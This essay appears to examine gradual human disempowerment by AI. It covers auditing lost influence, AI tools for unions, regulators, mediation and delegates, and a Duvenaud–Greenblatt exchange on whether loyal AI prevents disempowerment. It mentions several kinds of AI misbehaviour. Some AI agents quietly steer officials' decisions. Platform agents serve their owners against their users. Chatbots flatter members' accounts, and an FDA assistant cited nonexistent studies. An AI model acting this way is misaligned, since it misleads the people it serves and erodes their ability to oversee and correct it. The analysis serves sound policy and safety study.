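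The proof assistant Lean could confirm that an official index of human influence followed its formula, but not that the formula measured the right thing. Officials also can't create a society that has lost a known amount of influence to test whether an AI auditor detects the loss. If ten AI models all reported that people were still in charge, they might be right, or they might have learned the same reassuring view from similar training data. Their agreement would be weak evidence, and officials would have no known correct answers against which to measure the models' shared errors.

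People can answer some narrower questions by observation, such as how long an office can keep running with its software switched off. A minister could order a ministry to reverse 100 decisions, then have people contact those affected to see how many reversals took effect. But the ministry could pass both tests while its officials were losing influence in other ways. For example, officials might choose their orders from a list the software had written, even if the software carried out every order they gave.

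The best way to investigate whether people are losing the capacity to correct AI would be for people to examine a sample of decisions themselves. A panel could choose 50 government decisions at random and interview the people who made them. It would ask who had proposed each decision, which alternatives they had considered, and whether they could explain the choice without consulting AI. Unions, courts and opposition parties could each appoint members, so that the members would be less likely to share a blind spot.

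The interviews would not be conclusive. Officials may believe they made a decision themselves when AI had steered them towards it, and panel members who got their information from the same AI might not notice. But the panel could repeat the interviews every few years with the same questions. If officials could explain 40 of the 50 decisions the first time and only 20 the next, people could see that something was wrong without agreeing on a definition of influence.

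## Whether AI tools can make up for lost leverage

A panel that found officials could no longer explain their decisions would still have to get somebody to act on that finding. Companies and governments are good at this because they can pay lawyers to find the right rule, analysts to read the files and staff to keep a campaign going for years. AI now does part of that work very cheaply, so people might gain knowledge and organisation while they lose the influence that came with their jobs.

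Suppose 5,000 people think a city's software has wrongly refused them housing benefit. They share their refusal letters, and an AI system compares the letters with the rules and finds within a day that most of the refusals went to people with irregular wages. It drafts an appeal for each person, a complaint for the court and a two-page summary for the council. Most people don't have a union or a legal non-profit to do this work for them, as people falsely accused of fraud in Michigan did.

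Regulators could gain as much, because an inspectorate with ten staff could use AI tools to check every file instead of a small sample. The tools would also improve as AI did, so people trying to correct problems would get more help as the pressure on them grew. People could use the tools even if they didn't have a job.

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) argues that people should speed up the development of such tools. Companies will probably build most of them eventually, but a delay of a few months could matter when AI is improving quickly. A tool for checking compliance with a treaty, for instance, is much more useful if it arrives before the technology the treaty is meant to limit. People can help by collecting examples of good work to train on, writing tests, securing computing power or making a tool easier to use. They can do this without anyone's agreement, whereas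 delaying a dangerous technology often requires a consensus.

### Finding the facts

AI forecasts could help people identify which problems to address while they still have leverage. A union that knew which jobs an employer was likely to automate in three years could bargain over them while the employer still needed those workers. By the summer of 2025, an AI system from the startup Mantic had come eighth among more than 500 entrants in a forecasting contest run by the website Metaculus. Forethought hopes that opponents who trusted the same forecaster would also agree more easily on what was coming. But leading models tend to make the same forecasting errors, so both sides could confidently prepare for something that doesn't happen.

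Unions already use AI to read documents. *AI on the Union Side* (Dillon, 2026) describes how Local 1-2 of the Utility Workers Union of America, which has nearly 8,000 members, used AI to turn decades of grievance files into standard records of dates, worksites, supervisors, contract articles and settlements. Representatives can then see that one supervisor disciplines far more people than others, or that a department keeps breaking the same safety rule. A single claimant or employee cannot see such patterns. Dillon, the union's executive vice president, calls the tools "force multipliers" but gives no figures for time saved or grievances won.

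Advice from chatbots can also make a union's work harder. According to the TUC, the federation of British unions, representatives are receiving huge volumes of casework that members have prepared with AI, and much of it is flawed. Chatbots get employment law wrong or apply American law. They also tend to accept the member's account and recommend legal action where negotiation would work better. Correcting this advice leaves representatives less time for the members who need help. The teachers' union NASUWT has been more cautious. According to the TUC's *How are unions using AI?*, the union has piloted a chatbot that answers questions about working conditions but leaves advice on individual cases to trained people.

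Among regulators, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has the clearest figures. It uses software to search for misleading financial promotions, and it made firms change or withdraw 573 in 2021, 8,582 in 2022 and 19,766 in 2024. The regulator also changed its priorities during those years, so the increase was not all due to software, and searching the web for adverts is much simpler than examining an advanced AI model. Still, a body with limited staff corrected far more problems than before. Firms complied because the regulator can restrict their business if they refuse.

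AI has given mixed results on harder work. The US Food and Drug Administration gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025. An official who took part in an earlier trial said AI took minutes to do some review tasks that used to take three days. In July, CNN reported that employees had caught Elsa citing studies that did not exist. One official's impression is weak evidence, and reviewers who have to check every citation may lose much of the time they saved.

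### Helping people agree

The best-tested tool for coordination is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reported experiments with 5,734 people.

Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system then uses these predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. Members see the leading drafts, vote, and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new set of statements for a final vote.

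The election matters because it can produce a compromise that few people would have put first. Suppose five tenants are choosing between a rent strike, a petition and doing nothing. Two most want a strike, two would rather do nothing, and all four rank a petition second. Only the fifth ranks the petition first. The petition would beat either alternative head-to-head by three votes to two, and the Habermas Machine's voting method would pick it.

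Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Groups also disagreed less after AI mediation, but not after unmediated discussion. The results held in a virtual citizens' assembly whose members were chosen to resemble the British population. The AI's lead over human mediators was modest, but it produced its statements in seconds, which would make it much easier to run thousands of groups at once.

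Faster consultation could matter a great deal. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, doctors and advocates in the United States helped redesign the rules for allocating donated kidneys. The result won wide praise, but the process took 20 years. If AI had cut that to two, many patients would have benefited sooner. The consultation worked, though, because the people in charge of the rules were willing to change them.

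*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reviews several objections to the aim of consensus, including Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with free deliberation. This could be a serious problem for people trying to correct an institution. If claimants want the city to switch off its software and the supplier wants to keep the contract, a mediator looking for common ground might propose "responsible use with appropriate oversight," which everyone could sign without stopping the refusals.

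AI can also help people bargain. Students at Harvey Mudd College built a search tool for UNITE HERE, a union that represents more than 300,000 hotel and other service workers in North America. According to Harvey Mudd College's *RAG-powered Union Contract Explorer* (2026), negotiators can use it to find and compare clauses from earlier contracts, with citations. The language model runs on the union's own equipment, so employers and cloud companies don't see what negotiators search for.

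Forethought goes further and proposes an AI mediator that takes confidential information from each side and looks for a deal. Suppose a union would accept a 4% raise and an employer would pay up to 6%, but neither will say so. A mediator that both trusted could tell them a deal was possible and suggest 5%, which would spare them a strike. If the employer later automates most of the work, it may be willing to pay only 1%, and the mediator would correctly report that no deal exists. Better negotiation helps people find a deal that their leverage makes possible, but it doesn't restore leverage they have lost.

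### Delegates that speak for their users

Few people have time to discuss every decision that affects them, even with a fast mediator. Some researchers therefore want to give each person an AI delegate. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website they built for such delegates. Each delegate interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and then joins discussions without them. It writes an opinion, may propose a group statement, and ranks the statements other delegates propose.

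By May 2026 the site had 159 agents, 140 deliberations and 2,404 opinions. The agents seem to have lost much of what made their users different from one another. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each deliberation were, with 1 as the maximum. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for those based on a fresh interview about the topic. The exact gap is uncertain because only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. Longer notes about a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive.

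Users could correct their agents at any time, and the site emailed them weekly reminders to check. Only 8 of 91 users revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Corrections did not change what an agent had already said in other deliberations, so a very active agent could leave its user with dozens of mistakes to find and fix.

The deliberations also tended to produce vague conclusions. Two AI judges rated the winning statements 1.5 and 2.2 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them, where 2 meant a general direction without specifics. Telling a model to write something specific raised the scores to 2.9 and 3.9, but both judges rated the result less representative of the agents' views.

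Habermolt is a research project, and later versions may represent people much better. Still, its results suggest that counting delegates is a risky way to measure participation. A city could report that 90% of residents had taken part in a decision when most had never heard of it and had about as much influence over it as a minister who signs whatever the software recommends.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, are more concerned about who controls the delegate. A platform agent serves the interests of the company that owns it, such as Google or Amazon. If it books a hotel, it may favour one that pays the company a commission. An agent advocate works only for its user. It could search every site, refuse to hand over personal data and move the user's records to a competing platform. Kapoor and colleagues think advocates could also do some of the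 work of organising users, who rarely act together against a platform because it takes too much effort.

They expect platform agents to win by default, since big companies already have the users, data and money. To prevent this, they want capable models that anyone can run, publicly funded computing power, common technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out agent advocates. Many of these measures need a government that can make large companies comply. Agent advocates therefore cannot be the original source of people's leverage, though they might help people use it.

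Kapoor and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to guarantee an agent's loyalty, and that a company selling advocates could later turn them into platform agents. They hope advocates will organise users, but concede that advocates do not address collective-action problems. These positions are consistent because organising people is a different task from getting them to cooperate. An advocate can find 10,000 people who would all gain from leaving a platform and arrange a date, but it cannot by itself remove each person's reason to stay if the others stay.

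### When the other side has the same tools

Suppose a company's lawyers write 200 pages of argument a month and a union's lawyers write 20. If AI lets both write ten times as much, the company produces 2,000 pages and the union 200, so the company still has a tenfold advantage. The arbitrator has 2,200 pages to read instead of 220, and the resulting delay probably helps whichever side can wait longer.

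AI tools can still help people who start with no lawyer, even when the other side uses AI too. Suppose a benefits office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a year, and the forms are so difficult that only 10 of those people appeal. Eight of them win. With AI help, 500 appeal. The office also uses AI and gets better at defending its decisions, so only half the appeals succeed, but 250 people now get their money instead of eight.

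How much people gain from AI tools depends on what was holding them back. If they lacked money or staff, the richer side can usually buy more of whatever AI makes possible. If they did not know they had a case or could not write an appeal, they may need only basic competence, which the other side already had. US health insurance has plenty of room for this second kind of gain. The health-policy organisation KFF found that people with HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims in 2023, and that insurers reversed 44% of the denials they appealed. Those who appealed may have had unusually strong cases, but many others probably gave up money they were owed.

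The office could respond by shortening the deadline for appeals, charging a fee, or letting a backlog grow. Claimants would then need a court or council to protect the right to appeal, because writing better appeals would no longer help.

Employers can also use AI to make organising harder. A document from court proceedings between Amazon and the Canadian union Unifor describes a tool called Atlas. Amazon appears to use it to predict dissent among workers in Britain, the United States and Canada, according to Novara Media's *Amazon ‘Uses AI in Warehouses to Predict Whether Workers Will Join Unions’* (2026). *Amazon accused of using 'Orwellian' AI-powered union surveillance system* (Collins, 2026) reports that Atlas monitored sites around the world, and Britain's GMB union called such tools "Orwellian." Amazon denied wrongdoing when *Documents reveal how Amazon managers are trained to spot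 union activity* (Sagan, 2026) reported on its training materials.

The two sides are badly matched in this case. Amazon has more than 1.5 million employees, data on how its warehouse staff work, and one of the world's largest cloud-computing businesses. A union trying to recruit those staff may not have a list of their names. If Amazon can predict which warehouse will organise next, it can send managers there before most workers have heard of the campaign.

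Tools for reaching agreement can also help the powerful. Forethought warns that they could let cliques gain and keep power in ways that harm everyone else. A dozen executives can already agree more easily than a million customers, and they have more to gain from a secret deal. AI might help the customers more because they now find it harder to agree, but the executives are likely to get the tools first.

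### Who gets the strongest models

Even if everyone has some AI help, the government might have much better help. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud says good advice from AI that truly serves its users is the biggest reason for hope, but he doubts that powerful institutions will allow it. Almost everyone agrees that AI should refuse to help people build bombs, but Duvenaud asks whether it should also refuse to help organise a very effective protest. A government that felt threatened might say yes, keep obedient AI for itself and leave the public with "hobbled civilian versions."

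This is a prediction about what governments will want, not evidence that they have acted on it. But they would not need a new system of control, because companies already train models to refuse dangerous requests. A government could press companies to add "unlawful assembly" to the list, and users might never know what a model had been trained to omit.

Access is already unequal for commercial reasons. Leading AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and the best downloadable models are some months behind the best that companies sell. The US government's voluntary reviews of models before release have good safety reasons behind them, but they could also let the government learn what a model can do before the public does.

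A weaker model is often good enough. A union that needs to find every severance clause in 500 contracts gains little from a more capable one. A tool like UNITE HERE's, running on the union's own equipment, would keep working if a supplier or government changed its policy. The gap in capability matters more when the two sides' AIs compete directly. If a government's AI can find protest organisers faster than the organisers' AI can hide them, it makes little difference that both are very capable.

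Downloadable models offer some protection because a government cannot easily recall every copy. But they still need chips and electricity, and Kapoor and colleagues expect the most useful agents to need more computing power than people's own devices can provide for some time. If citizens have to rent that power from a few companies, a government only has to persuade those companies to refuse them service.

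### Whether loyal delegates would be enough

People might still lose their influence even if everyone had a powerful AI delegate that served them faithfully. Duvenaud discussed this possibility in an online exchange with the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt.

Greenblatt agreed with a commenter who argued that AI could solve gradual disempowerment if it worked as an extension of its user, accepting correction and having no separate aims. On this view, people with such AI would effectively become more capable and would use that ability to protect their interests. Greenblatt recognised that Kulveit and colleagues disagreed. He suspected they expected people to lose out even if everyone had loyal AI and still controlled their own assets.

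Duvenaud confirmed this but was not certain he was right. He thinks the disagreement depends on whether collective-action problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter at the same time.

He gave the example of several small states in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race. They might also compete to make irreversible threats first, since a state that has already bound itself to attack can demand that the others back down. A state with a weaker diplomat might reject even a fair agreement, for fear that the complicated terms would eventually leave it powerless.

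Duvenaud also imagined monkeys whose forest lies beside a human city. Some monkeys have honest human representatives who understand the city well. But governments and companies that care nothing for monkeys keep growing, and they bid more and more for the land. The representatives also have to spend time serving the monkeys, so they earn less than other humans. Even without any betrayal, all the monkeys, including those with good investments, eventually sell the forest, and rent uses up what they have left.

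Greenblatt could reply that the monkeys' representatives should have acted while the monkeys still owned the whole forest. Duvenaud partly agrees, since he expects AI that serves one person or organisation to eventually start working on the wider problem on their behalf. It is much less clear whether it will start early enough.

Better AI probably helps most when people fail to cooperate because they lack information. If two countries agreed to limit how much they delegate to AI, for example, AI inspectors could help the agreement last by detecting cheating sooner. AI advice helps much less if cheating brings a permanent lead, because an AI loyal to one country would accurately tell it that it would gain by breaking the agreement.

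### What makes anyone listen

So far, AI tools mostly restore people's competence and ability to coordinate. They can help people show that a decision is wrong, find others who agree and write a convincing demand. But the demand is effective only if someone has to respond to it or happens to want to.

Journalists at Politico had that kind of force when their newsroom introduced AI reporting tools that made errors. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), management had not got the union's permission, so the union went to arbitration, and management dismantled the tools. Without a contract, pointing out the errors might still have worked, but managers could have simply disagreed. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, told Axios that "without a contract and without a union, you have no say." His union now has 85 to 90 contracts with rules on AI.

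The simple model of concern and capacity gives a rough idea of how far tools can compensate. If they double the effect of people's remaining capacity, the loss of influence settles at 9% instead of 20%, and the critical threshold moves from 80% to 91%. That is a large improvement, but the threshold remains because doubling zero capacity still gives zero. To remove the threshold, tools would have to preserve some leverage of their own.

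Votes are people's most obvious source of leverage. AI can compare what candidates promised with how they voted, and help volunteers check electoral rolls and published counts for mistakes. This makes it harder to cheat voters without anyone noticing. If a government loses and refuses to leave, the evidence may lead to protests, but the outcome will depend on what soldiers and officials do.

Courts and independent reviewers also give ordinary people a way to force an answer. A patient whose US health insurer rejects an appeal can often ask for an independent review, and the insurer has to accept the result, so a better argument can change the outcome. AI could also help after a victory. If a court ordered an agency to repay 300,000 people, their lawyers could use AI to track the payments and give the judge a list of everyone who had not been paid. The agency would find it much harder to quietly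 ignore the order, though it could still openly defy it.

Owning shares could help people who no longer earn wages. Many small shareholders never vote because reading company reports takes too long. AI delegates could vote for them, and if these shareholders together held 15% of a company, its directors would have a reason to pay attention. But some companies give their founders extra votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its shares, so the other shareholders could not outvote him even if they all voted together.

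Control of computing power may become more important as AI does more of the work. A union, court or city with its own computers could keep using AI after a supplier cut it off. Publicly owned computing would also give citizens something companies might need, provided the public could decide who used it.

Towns where companies want to build could bargain now for lasting access to AI. In return for a permit, for example, a town could require a data centre to reserve some of its computing capacity for legal-aid groups and local inspectors, under a 30-year contract enforceable in court. AI could help residents draft the contract and check that the company kept to it. The town would get those terms only because the company still needed its land.
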